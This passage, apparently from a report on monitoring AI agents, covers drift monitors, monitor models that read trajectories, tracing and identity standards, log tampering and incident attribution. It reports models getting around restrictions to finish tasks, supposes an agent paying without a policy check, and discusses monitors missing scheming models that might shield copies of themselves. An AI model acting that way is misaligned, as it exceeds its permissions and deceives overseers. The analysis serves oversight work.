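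This makes a serious change easy to miss in the average. Suppose the refund agent began paying before checking the policy, and the measure of tool order fell from 1 to 0. That measure has a third of the 25% weight for tools, so if every other measure stayed at 1, the index would fall only to about 0.92. Even if all three tool measures fell to 0, the index would be exactly 0.75, which is still not below the threshold.

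Some of Rath's evidence that drift causes harm is also circular. Drifted systems needed 0.98 human interventions per task, compared with 0.31 for stable ones. But the index already includes the rate of human intervention, so systems with low scores would tend to need more of it by definition.

Marín and Chaudhary argue that agents which don't adapt their controls will break at least one safety limit within hundreds of operations of the first sign of trouble. They present Rath's simulated results as observations, citing them under the heading "Anchoring to observed data." Their other source is closer to field evidence. It consists of 11 case studies from two weeks in which researchers tried to make live agents fail in a laboratory. These are useful for learning what can go wrong, but of little use for estimating how fast an agent drifts when nobody is attacking it.

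Marín and Chaudhary leave RiskGate's empirical evaluation for later work, but part of the design already looks doubtful. They say they would rather accept false alarms than miss violations. However, the rule the system can use to learn its own alert thresholds penalises a false alarm by 2 points and a missed anomaly by only 1, which pushes the thresholds towards missing more anomalies.

RiskGate also predicts failure by fitting a straight line to the last 50 values of its overall index and estimating when the index will reach zero. If the index is 0.6 and falling by 0.017 a second, it will reach zero in about 35 seconds. Since the index averages several limits, one limit may already have failed while the average is still positive. In such cases the prediction overestimates the time left and the warning would come too late, although Marín and Chaudhary call the prediction "conservative". They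 rely on separate checks of each limit to catch these failures earlier.

### The Golden Path

An agent's tool calls may stay the same while its reasons for them change. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) describe an agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications but starts doing so for different reasons, which someone could exploit. To detect this, they compare the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, with an approved baseline they call the Golden Path.

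A separate model turns the reasoning from each trajectory into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers. For the riskiest agents, the baseline is the average of at least 500 validated trajectories, and people must have reviewed at least a tenth of them. The monitor compares this baseline with the average of the latest 100 trajectories. The drift score is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two averages, so it is 0 if they point the same way. A score slightly above the threshold leads to human review, and a score more than 1.5 times the threshold takes the agent out of service.

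Narayanan and Nagaraj ran their simulation without any language models, using random vectors to stand in for the agents' reasoning. All ten normal agents stayed within bounds, and the monitor flagged all seven agents with drift. The clean separation isn't surprising, because Narayanan and Nagaraj had moved those seven agents' vectors far from the baseline, giving drift scores 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold. The result shows that the arithmetic works, but not that harmful changes in real reasoning would move the vectors that far.

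The simulation's more useful finding is about setting the threshold. An obvious approach is to split the 500 baseline trajectories into two halves and measure how much the halves differ by chance. In use, though, the monitor compares an average of 500 with an average of only 100, which fluctuates more. The chance difference is proportional to

1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 for the two halves,

and 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 in use.

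Normal drift scores are therefore about 1.5 times as high as expected from the calibration. In the simulation, this mistake led to false flags on about 90% of normal agents in the riskiest tier, when the target was 5%. Drawing repeated samples of 500 and 100 from the approved trajectories fixes the problem. The shop could make the same mistake with tool shares if it set a threshold by comparing whole days and then applied it to single hours.

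Averages are also poor at detecting rare problems. If five of the latest 100 trajectories followed a completely different line of reasoning, the drift score would rise by only about 0.001, well below the thresholds of around 0.02 for the riskiest agents. The method could detect a general change in how an agent reasons, but would probably miss occasional alarming actions.

Narayanan and Nagaraj also acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. They treat a large change in that reasoning as a signal to look more closely. Whenever the supplier changed the underlying model, they would suspend the agent and rebuild its baseline.

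### A model that reads whole trajectories

Another model can read the trajectory directly, without first reducing it to counts, states or a vector. This monitor model receives the agent's instructions and goal along with every step, and judges whether the agent did something it shouldn't have. It could detect that the customer received $80 for a $60 lamp even though nobody had written a rule about it. It might also find the explanation, such as a note by the agent that the policy tool had timed out and it would pay anyway.

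A monitor model is a grader, so it has a grader's faults, and it costs much more than a state machine.

In March 2026, OpenAI described using this method to monitor its staff's coding agents. GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most capable model, read everything the agents saw and did, including their tool calls and chains of thought. The monitoring covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and more serious cases went to people for review within 30 minutes. OpenAI found that its models could be too quick to get around restrictions so that they could finish a user's task. At that point it had found no sabotage and no scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goal.

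Unlike the results for MI9 and the Golden Path, this evidence comes from the field. It shows that a company can run such a monitor on nearly all of its agents' work, but not what share of the bad behaviour the monitor catches. The monitor covered 99.9% of the work but could still have misclassified some of it. The remaining 0.1% came mainly from custom and local set-ups, which may not be typical of the rest.

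OpenAI also reported that the monitor flagged everything its employees had independently reported, along with other cases that nobody had. That is encouraging, but people mostly report what is easy to notice. Suppose there were 100 incidents, 20 obvious and 80 subtle:

| | Incidents | Reported by staff | Flagged by the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Subtle | 80 | 0 | 30 |
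| Total | 100 | 10 | 50 |

The monitor flags all ten incidents that staff reported and 40 more, yet it misses half of the total.

The monitor may have missed incidents even though it caught all ten that staff reported, because staff tend to notice obvious incidents, which the monitor is also more likely to catch. Ecologists estimate animal populations from two incomplete counts by multiplying the counts and dividing by the number of animals that appear in both. Here that formula gives 10 × 50 / 10 = 50 incidents, which would mean that the monitor had missed none, but it wrongly assumes that staff are as likely to notice an incident the monitor misses as one it catches. Even if the ten reports were a random sample of all incidents, ten matches out of ten would be compatible with a monitor that misses about a quarter of them.

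Testers can better estimate the miss rate by planting known cases. They can create trajectories with violations that range from obvious to subtle, mix them with normal traffic and count how many the monitor misses. This measures the miss rate only for the kinds of violation the testers thought of. Reading a random sample by hand could turn up other kinds, but rare violations would take as long to appear as rare faults do in the shop's hand checks.

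Using a company's best model to monitor agents built on the same model or a close relative is also a problem. The two may share blind spots, and if the model ever began to scheme, it might not report a copy of itself. An OpenAI researcher has said that the company runs several monitors on each trajectory, including older models. This helps to the extent that the older models notice things the newest one misses or would hide. Planted cases could also test whether they do.

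## Recording the context of an event

A monitor model and the people who review its flags can judge only what the shop gives them to read. Suppose that on Monday, the first day of the shoe promotion, the shop logs this entry: at 14:02:11, the agent refunded $90 on order 5512 without a policy check. The entry doesn't show whether the agent broke a rule, the policy tool failed, or this was a normal shoe refund. The table adds seven kinds of context, one at a time.

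| Context | What the shop's records contain | How the reading changes |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | The customer who placed the order, from her own account | A thief is less likely |
| The goal | Since that morning, shoe refunds need no policy check | The refund may be allowed |
| Permissions | The agent may pay up to $150 without asking staff | The amount was within its limit |
| Versions | The same model and prompt (its standing instructions) as that morning, when the unchecked refunds were nearly all for shoes | A new version is not the obvious explanation |
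| Preceding steps | The agent looked up the order, which was for a coat, and then paid | The promotion did not cover this refund |
| What the agent had read | The order record lists the coat under "Footwear" | The agent applied the promotion to wrong information |
| What else changed | At 13:30, a member of staff reorganised the catalogue and moved 40 coats into "Footwear" | Other refunds on those coats probably have the same fault |

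A reviewer with only the bare entry might remove the agent's refund tool. With all seven rows, the reviewer would have someone correct the catalogue and then look for other refunds on the 40 coats, although the record alone doesn't prove that the catalogue caused the payment. Partial context can also mislead, since a reviewer who stopped after the fourth row would have attributed the refund to the promotion and closed the case.

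The last row doesn't come from the agent's log. The shop would find it only by keeping a separate, dated history of changes to the catalogue, and it should keep similar histories for its promotions, prompts and software.

### How a trace links the records

Even one refund leaves records in several programs. A trace is the linked record of all the operations that served one task, and each operation in it is a span. The coat refund might produce seven spans:

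| Span | Operation | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| A | Handle the customer's request | None |
| B | Ask the model what to do | A |
| C | Look up the order | A |
| D | Query the order database | C |
| E | Ask the model what to do next | A |
| F | Issue the refund | A |
| G | Move the money | F |

All seven spans have the same trace identifier. Each span also has its own identifier and, except for A, the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it. A program can use these identifiers to rebuild the whole tree, even if the spans arrive out of order from different machines.

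The order database and the payment service can record the right trace identifier only if the agent's software sends it to them. The usual format for this is W3C's *Trace Context* (2019), from the consortium that sets standards for the web. W3C has since made it a full Recommendation. It defines a short header to attach to each request. Dapr's *W3C trace context overview*, from an open-source toolkit for connecting services, gives this example:

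`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

The long string is the trace identifier, and the shorter one identifies the span that sent the request. The leading 00 is the version of the format, and the final 01 means the sender is recording this trace. The payment service would create its own span with the sender's span as the parent. If it then called a bank, it would pass on the same trace identifier but put its own span identifier in the header.

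If a request arrives without a trace identifier, Dapr creates a new one, so a single program that drops the header splits the trace in two. The payment would then look like a separate task, with no customer and no order lookup before it.

### What OpenTelemetry records by default

Trace Context links spans but doesn't specify what they should contain. Many developers use OpenTelemetry for that, the standard that MI9 extends with its own kinds of events. Greptime (2026), a database company, points out that tracing tools already had standard spans for web requests and database queries, but none for running an agent. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI add spans for creating an agent, running it, calling a model and using a tool.

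These conventions are unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. Their status was still "Development", so names and rules may change. Some software already follows them. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring tools, notes that the programming agent Claude Code sets many of the attributes itself.

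OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, in the text from before the move, sorts attributes by requirement level. A span for a model call must name the operation and the provider. It should include the conversation's identifier and the requested model if they are available. The name of the model that answered and the number of tokens (pieces of text) used are recommended. The instructions, the customer's messages, the model's replies, and the arguments and results of tool calls are opt-in.

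With the default settings, the trace of the coat refund would show that the agent called a refund tool at 14:02:11 and which model it was using. It would omit the order number and the $90, which were arguments of that call, and the word "Footwear", which was in the result of an earlier call. This record would be enough to count unchecked refunds but not to explain this one.

The recorded provider may also not be the company that runs the model, because many companies accept requests in OpenAI's format. Automatic tracing may miss a tool that the shop wrote itself, in which case an engineer has to add the span by hand. Programs that use version 1.36 or earlier are supposed to stay on that version unless someone switches them over, so two of the shop's programs may record the same fact under different names.

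OpenTelemetry leaves content out by default because it is large and often private. For live systems where size or privacy is a problem, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference to it in the span. Engineers could then see the timing of every refund, while fewer people could open the conversations.

### Where the link breaks

A trace works well for one task inside one organisation, but less well when agents start other agents, keep memory between sessions or act through another company's service.

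If the refund agent starts a second agent through the shop's own software, that software can pass on the trace identifier as it would to any service. But if the agent writes a script that calls a model directly, the script may not pass it on. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) noted that there was no method for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), the access tokens that online services issue cannot link a sub-agent to the agent that created it, or link one agent's activity across several services. Network addresses are also unreliable for this, because they change and several users may share one.

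When an agent keeps notes between sessions, the trace of one session may not show why the agent acted as it did. Suppose the agent saves a note on Monday that a customer's refunds need no check, and reads it on Thursday before paying her $140. Thursday's trace may include the note, but the conversation that produced it is in Monday's trace. The shop could store the original session's trace identifier with every note, so that a reviewer could find that conversation as long as the shop still has Monday's trace.

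When an agent acts through another company, each side has part of the record. In an example from Michael Zureik, an adviser to the identity company Indicio, a traveller called Sarah gives her household's AI assistant the login to her frequent-flyer account, and it redeems 120,000 miles without her approval. The assistant may have been acting on her husband's question about flights, or an intruder may have taken control of it. The airline can tell from its records that the miles are gone but not who was behind it, according to Biometric Update's *Indicio*. Indicio sells a product for this problem, but airlines also seem worried about it. United said on 11 November 2026 that it would block unauthorised third-party agents, after seeing unintended purchases and account changes.

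Identifying the customer doesn't establish what the agent was allowed to do. In the same month, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank rated how well existing public systems handle agents, according to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*. She rated them strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, but only partial at establishing on whose behalf an agent acts. A way to confirm that a specific action falls within the agent's authority was still "to be built". She wants every grant of authority to record who gave it, who may act, what they may do and within what limits, whether it is still valid, and whether the holder may pass it on.

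### Identifiers for agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's chat session. The ID would include a unique identifier and attributes such as test results, past incidents, or links to the instance that created this one and to any it has created. An investigator who found one of 50 sub-agents sending scam messages could use those links to trace it back to the original instance.

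The separate IDs matter because two sessions with the same model can behave quite differently, for instance if an attacker has hijacked one of them. However, the working definition of an instance leaves out memory, so it doesn't solve the problem of Monday's note. (An appendix offers a more general definition.)

An ID is useful only if others can trust it. Chan and colleagues consider three attacks. An attacker could change an ID on its way to the recipient, which an encrypted connection prevents, or forge an ID in someone else's name, which a digital signature prevents. An attacker could also attach a genuine ID to a different agent, and preventing this requires a way to bind the ID to the agent's actual output. Even a verified ID may contain false information if its author was careless or dishonest. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments with IDs, mainly for agents that move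 money or contact people, and would still let agents without IDs use services.

*Visibility into AI Agents* pairs identifiers with activity logs. Chan and colleagues suggest that both the organisation running the agent and the companies whose tools it uses should keep logs, since each has information the other lacks. The logs would be more detailed where the risk is higher. By August 2026, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) listed both measures as foundational: a log of the full chain of actions and messages, and identifiers that distinguish between otherwise identical agents.

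Companies have adopted much less than this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined public information on 30 leading agents, so it may miss practices that companies don't publish. Seven agents published fixed identifying text and network addresses that websites could check, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. The signature lets a website confirm that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but it doesn't identify the session or the user. Ten of the 30 gave users detailed traces of their actions, and 12 offered no usage monitoring or only told users when they had reached a limit.

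Since then, standards bodies have worked mostly on drafts. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) described a possible NIST project on linking an agent's actions to its identity and to the person who authorised them. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), and the project was still collecting comments in November. On 10 November, the Linux Foundation took in Agent Name Service, which ties an agent's name to an internet domain and has the support of 11 organisations, according to GoDaddy's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service* (2026). Its specifications are also drafts. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes how the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes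 many of the internet's technical standards, discussed delegation and traceability for agents at its meeting in San Francisco. She also asks what identifying an agent reveals about the person it works for.

### The privacy objection

A record of an event's context may reveal a great deal about the people involved. A customer returning a coat may explain that her husband has died, and a full record keeps that explanation alongside her name and address. Chan and colleagues point out that if people use agents for most of their errands, a log of what the agents did is close to a log of their lives. They add that agents may be easier to watch than people, because agents' activity passes through a few companies. Governments or the companies themselves could abuse this visibility.

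Employees have a similar complaint. OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents, for example, covers nearly everything its staff ask those agents to do. At the shop, the traces would record which employee overruled the agent and how long each case took, and a manager could use them to rank staff. Staff who knew this might stop overruling the agent, and the shop would lose one of its better signals of wrong refunds.

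The objection is weaker against some kinds of context than others. Records of software versions, permissions, promotions and catalogue changes contain little private information, and together with the order itself they were enough to explain the coat refund without anyone reading what the customer wrote. Cases are harder when the explanation lies in the conversation, such as when a customer's message contains instructions meant to trick the agent. The shop can reduce the harm in these cases in several ways, but each has a drawback.

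Redaction removes names, addresses and card numbers before storage. But if it also removes the order number, a reviewer can't match the conversation to the payment. Replacing each name with a consistent code still lets the reviewer match records, though anyone who holds the list of codes can recover the names. Redaction can also miss details that together identify someone, such as a village and a rare illness.

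**Limited retention** means deleting records after a fixed time. *Visibility into AI Agents* mentions a "no-logging" option from Google that still kept logs for 72 hours. If the shop did the same, the conversation would be gone by the time a customer disputed a refund a week later. Faults that build up slowly would also require longer retention, and the law may set a minimum period.

**Restricted access** keeps the data but limits who can see it. Chan and colleagues distinguish how detailed the records are (totals, records without names, or records with names) from how many of them someone may see. An investigator might have to request specific records and give a compelling reason. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a similar idea, in which agents reveal only selected attributes, depending on who is checking. Restricting access can slow the response to an alert, since an engineer who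 gets one at night may have to wake someone for permission. The data still exists, so someone could steal it or a court could demand it. The shop could forbid the use of traces in appraisals, but employees would have to trust it to keep that rule.

**Aggregate analysis** looks for patterns across many conversations without showing anyone the individual ones. The best-known example is Anthropic's Clio (*Clio*, 2024). A model first extracts a short description of each conversation, such as what the user wanted, with instructions to omit personal details. Clio then groups similar descriptions, discards groups that are too small (fewer than 50 conversations, for example) and summarises the rest. Another model grades each summary from 1 to 5 for privacy.

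Clio could show the shop that many customers asked about coats on Monday, but not why the agent paid for order 5512. It is also designed to discard rare cases. A fault that affects one refund in 10,000 produces one conversation a day, or seven a week, so a weekly analysis with a minimum group size of 50 would never show it as a separate group.

The privacy protection is also incomplete. *Clio* acknowledges that its safeguards might all fail on the same conversation, and that a summary could expose something sensitive about a community without naming anyone in it. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) presents an attack that extracts private information from Clio's results. A minimum group size does not guarantee privacy, because someone could submit dozens of invented conversations to bring a small group up to the minimum.

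The shop could reasonably keep the non-private context for every refund and store conversations separately for a few weeks, with restricted access. It could keep a conversation longer if there is an alert or dispute about it. The shop would still lose the conversations behind any fault that nobody noticed in those weeks.

### Missing records, wrong clocks and altered logs

A trace can also be missing because the shop never kept it. According to the monitoring company Dynatrace, most tracing systems save money by capturing only a fraction of traces. If the shop kept a random 1%, it would have traces for about 100 of the day's 10,000 requests and about two of the 200 wrong decisions. Many systems can be set to keep every trace that contains a technical error, but a wrong refund usually doesn't involve a technical error. The shop should probably keep at least a short trace of every payment.

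To find gaps, the shop needs a record that doesn't depend on its tracing software. If the payment company's statement lists 5,000 refunds for a day and the traces contain 4,990, ten are missing. If all ten went through the same server, that server's tracing has probably failed.

Clocks that disagree can make events appear out of order, even if every message arrives promptly. Suppose the agent checks the policy at 14:02:10 and pays a second later, but the policy service's clock runs two seconds fast. The log will show the check at 14:02:12 and the payment at 14:02:11, so the agent will appear to have broken a rule it followed. Parent and child spans can expose some clock errors, because an operation can't begin before the one that started it, but they can't expose this one because the check and the payment have the same parent and neither started the other. The simplest solution is for the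 agent's own software to number its calls in order, or to time both with one clock.

Finally, an employee hiding a mistake, an intruder or an agent with access to its own records may alter the log. Booth and colleagues ask how agents' logs could be made tamper-proof and verifiable, but leave the question open. A common partial answer is to use hashes, which are short codes calculated from data. Almost any change to the data produces a different hash. If each log entry includes the hash of the one before, anyone who changes Monday's refund from $90 to $60 must recalculate the hashes in every later entry to hide the change. Someone who controls the whole log could do that, so the shop should regularly send the latest hash to an outside party, who can later check the log against it.

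This seems to conflict with deleting old conversations, since removing an entry also breaks the chain. The shop can avoid the conflict by putting only a hash of each conversation in the log and keeping the text elsewhere. It can then delete the text and leave the chain intact. (It should add a random number to the text before hashing, and delete that too, or someone could guess a short message and confirm the guess.)

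Hashes protect only what is already in the log, so they can't reveal a payment that nobody recorded or an entry that was false from the start. Comparing the log with the payment company's statement would catch a missing payment or a wrong amount, but not a false claim that the agent had checked the policy. The policy service should therefore keep its own record of each check, in a log that the agent can't edit.

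## Finding what caused a deviation

A staff member moved 40 coats into "Footwear" half an hour before the agent refunded one of them without a policy check. That makes the catalogue change a plausible cause, but in a busy shop almost any deviation will follow soon after some change. If staff make ten changes a week at random times to prompts, tools, promotions and the catalogue, about three quarters of deviations will begin within 24 hours after a change by chance alone.

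A change caused a deviation if the deviation would not have happened without it. Engineers cannot rerun Monday without the catalogue change, so they have to find or create cases that differ only in whether that change was made.

### More errors from an unchanged agent

Suppose the agent's error rate doubles from 2% to 4% in the week after engineers install a new prompt. In the same week, a delivery company starts losing parcels. Disputed requests, in which the customer's account conflicts with the shop's records, rise from 20% to 60% of all requests. The agent gets 1% of simple requests and 6% of disputed ones wrong, both before and after the prompt change.

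| | Simple requests | Wrong | Disputed requests | Wrong | All wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, per day | 8,000 | 80 (1%) | 2,000 | 120 (6%) | 200 (2%) |
| After, per day | 4,000 | 40 (1%) | 6,000 | 360 (6%) | 400 (4%) |

The agent is as accurate as before on each kind of request, so restoring the old prompt would not help. But it still makes 200 more wrong decisions a day than it used to.

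With *p* for each kind's share of requests and *e* for the agent's error rate on it, the change in the overall error rate splits into two sums:

change = Σ (new *p* − old *p*) · old *e* + Σ new *p* · (new *e* − old *e*).

The first sum is the effect of the change in the mix, here −0.4 × 1% + 0.4 × 6% = 2 percentage points. The second is the effect of the change in the agent's accuracy, which is zero here.

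If both the mix of requests and the agent's error rates change, the split between them is partly arbitrary. Suppose disputed requests rise to 40% and the agent's error rate on them rises to 8.5%, which also gives 4% overall. The formula attributes one percentage point to the mix and one to the agent. An equally valid version, which uses the new error rates in the first sum and the old shares in the second, attributes 1.5 points to the mix and 0.5 to the agent. The half-point difference arises only because the agent got worse at a kind of request that also became more common.

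A change in the mix of requests can also hide a fault. If disputed requests fell to 5% of the total while the error rate rose to 8% on them and 1.2% on the rest, the overall error rate would drop to about 1.5%, even though the agent had become worse at both kinds.

This calculation can also wrongly rule out the agent as the cause. Suppose the new prompt makes the agent's refusals so curt that customers write back to argue. Disputed requests rise while the error rate on each kind of request stays the same, so the formula attributes the whole increase in the overall error rate to the mix of requests, even though the prompt changed that mix. The shop therefore needs to find out why disputes rose before it rules out the prompt.

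### Checks that separate the explanations

The table shows what four checks would find if only one of three things had happened.

| What happened | Error rate within each kind of request | Requests still on the old prompt | Last month's requests, replayed today | Restoring the old prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More disputed requests | Unchanged | As many errors as with the new prompt | No more errors than last month | Does not help |
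| The new prompt made the agent worse | Higher | Fewer errors than with the new prompt | More errors, but only with the new prompt | Helps |
| The supplier changed the model for the worse | Higher | As many errors as with the new prompt | More errors with either prompt | Does not help |

**Splitting** the errors into groups takes the least work because the records already exist. Besides the kind of request, the shop can split them by software version and by route (the server, region or supplier that handled the request). If nearly all the extra errors come from one server, the customers are probably not the cause. But each split leaves fewer cases per group. A week of hand checks would now include about 840 disputed requests, enough to measure their error rate to within about 1.6 percentage points. Trying many splits also produces false alarms, just as repeating a daily test does, so the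 shop needs to confirm any surprising result on the next week's cases.

**Comparing with a group that did not get the change** works best if the shop plans it. Many companies first release a change to a small "canary" group. Suppose a random tenth of requests gets the new prompt and the rest keep the old one. If the error rate rises from 2% to 5% with the new prompt and from 2% to 4% with the old one, the prompt accounts for about one point of the increase, and something that affected all requests accounts for the other two. The choice has to be random because if the shop tried the prompt only on its English-speaking customers, they might differ from the rest in other ways.

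To measure a difference as small as that one-point gap to within a point either way, staff would have to check about 3,300 decisions in each group, which would take them more than a month. The grader model could do it in about a week, if it is equally accurate for both prompts.

**Replaying** a run can test the cause of a single deviation. For the coat refund, an engineer could run order 5512 again on a copy of the shop's systems, where no money moves, once with the coat under "Footwear" and once under "Coats". A model's answers can vary between runs, so each version needs several runs. If the agent skipped the policy check in 18 of 20 runs with the wrong category and 1 of 20 with the right one, the category would almost certainly be the cause, at least for the current model.

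The copy has to match the original closely. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) show how it can fail to. They saved a test environment partway through 24 tasks, restored each snapshot into five copies, and continued with a fixed program in place of a language model. The environment's tools failed at random, in 5% of calls in one experiment and 20% in another. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 tasks at the lower failure rate and 20 at the higher one. The snapshots had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed. Once they saved that too, every copy matched the original run. Engineers would have missed the problem if they had only compared the copies with each other or only checked the final score, which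 never differed.

**Reversing the change** is often the quickest check and also limits the harm. A drop in errors afterwards is weaker evidence if they were about to fall anyway, for instance because the lost parcels turned up that day. Seeing the errors return when the change is restored would be stronger evidence, but the shop should try that on copies, not on customers. If the reversal doesn't help, the change may still be one of several causes.

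### Anthropic's infrastructure faults of 2025

Several causes at once are much harder to find. Before Anthropic's engineers had found the routing fault of August 2025, two more faults began.

| Fault | Dates | Who it affected | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers meant for very long inputs received ordinary requests | From 5 August; fix released 4 September | Sonnet 4: 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August | Corrected routing |
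| A wrong setting occasionally made very unlikely pieces of text probable | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 throughout; share not published | Reversal |
| A compiler, which translates code for the chips, mishandled a shortcut for finding the likeliest next piece of text | From 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and some of Sonnet 4; share not published | Reversal on 4 September for Haiku and 12 September for Opus 3; later an exact method |

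The first sign was complaints in early August. By late August they were frequent and persistent enough for Anthropic to open an investigation. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed requests sent far more of them to the wrong servers, and complaints jumped. The engineers didn't immediately connect the two because the change seemed ordinary. The timing was a good lead, although it proved little by itself.

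The average share of affected requests also understates what some users experienced. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, and their follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. Other people noticed nothing, so the complaints contradicted one another.

Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The early fault would probably have been hard to detect from average scores. It affected 0.8% of requests, so it could lower an average score by at most 0.8 points, even if it ruined every affected answer. For a model that normally scores 80%, a test would need nearly 10,000 questions to reduce its margin of error to 0.8 points. Reading the bad answers would have been easier, but Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers may read conversations,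 especially ones that users haven't reported as feedback.

According to Anthropic, users' reports of specific changes, their examples of odd behaviour, and patterns across different uses helped isolate the faults. A complaint that Claude has got worse fits all three faults, but a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer, one of the symptoms Anthropic describes, suggests that the wrong setting was the cause.

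The compiler fault was hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the fault came and went depending on which other operations ran and whether debugging tools were on. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a related problem, and that workaround also masked the deeper compiler fault. They removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the cause. Anthropic never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway, which was sensible because reversing a change can be worthwhile before anyone has proved that it did harm.

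Public statements lagged behind the repairs. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page of status updates, listed two faults on 9 September but apparently omitted the wrong setting, which engineers had reversed a week earlier. It listed the routing fault as resolved, but the fix did not reach all servers until about 16 September on Anthropic's own platform and 18 September on Amazon's.

Anthropic promised evaluations that better separate working systems from broken ones, continuous quality evaluations on the systems that serve users, and tools for investigating user feedback without sacrificing privacy. It also added tests for unexpected characters.

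### Anthropic's product changes of 2026

The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 also had three causes, this time in the product around the model.

| Change | Dates | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Old reasoning deleted from sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
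| An instruction to keep text short | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic has not published what share of users each change affected. It began investigating in early March, when the complaints were again hard to distinguish from normal variation. Neither its staff's use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. But Anthropic quickly ruled out the hosted models, which narrowed the search to Claude Code and two related products.

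Anthropic had announced the lower reasoning effort in the product, and its own tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits. The company had misjudged what users wanted. It made the setting more visible, but most people stayed on the default, and after more complaints it restored the higher effort.

To save users money, the software was supposed to clear Claude's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session. A bug made it clear the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had done things. Users described it as forgetful and repetitive. Some also complained that they were reaching their usage limits too fast. Anthropic believes the bug caused this too, because the deletions stopped the software from reusing stored text. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated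 experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company, one of them by suppressing it in most sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

The instruction to write less limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 words in a final answer. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time, a method called ablation, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

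The evidence differs for each of the three changes. For the bug, engineers found a mechanism in the code that explains the symptoms. For the short answers, they had a controlled comparison, though the drop appeared in only one evaluation. For the reasoning effort, they had earlier tests and user reports. Anthropic gives no counts of complaints before and after each reversal, so outsiders can't check whether these changes account for all the problems.

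Anthropic has promised changes that address what went wrong. More of its employees will use the same version of Claude Code as the public. It will run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the product's standing instructions, and test the effect of removing individual lines. Changes that might make Claude less capable will get a longer trial period. Anthropic is also giving its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code, because in a later test Opus 4.7 found the bug when given that code, while Opus 4.6 did not.

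### Locating the failing step automatically

Both investigations took weeks of expert work. When an agent fails a single task, a language model might do some of that work by reading the agent's trajectory and identifying the step that went wrong.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the best-known test for identifying what caused a failure. It has 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, three experts identified the responsible agent and the decisive step, defined as the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. This took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

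GPT-4o identified the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once, compared with about 21% for random guessing. It identified the right step most often when it read one step at a time, but its accuracy was still only 14.2%, compared with about 12% for random guessing. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, it almost never identified the right step.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a harder task, finding and classifying every error in a trace. Its 148 traces contain 841 errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both located and classified correctly 18% of errors on research questions and 5% on programming tasks, or about 11% overall.

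Some later gains came from better records. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 220 failures with records of each agent's inputs as well as its outputs. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) improved the method instead. It first has a model work out which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources. Its scores are the highest reported here, but they come from the method's own developers.

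| Test | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When (2025) | GPT-4o, best result for each column | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When (October 2026) | Three newer models, whole log at once | about 62% | 15–18% |
| Who&When (October 2026) | DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| 220 failures with fuller records | Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| The same failures | Inputs, outputs and system details | 65.9% | 30.3% |
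| The same failures | The same, plus re-running parts of the task | 66.7% | 33.3% |
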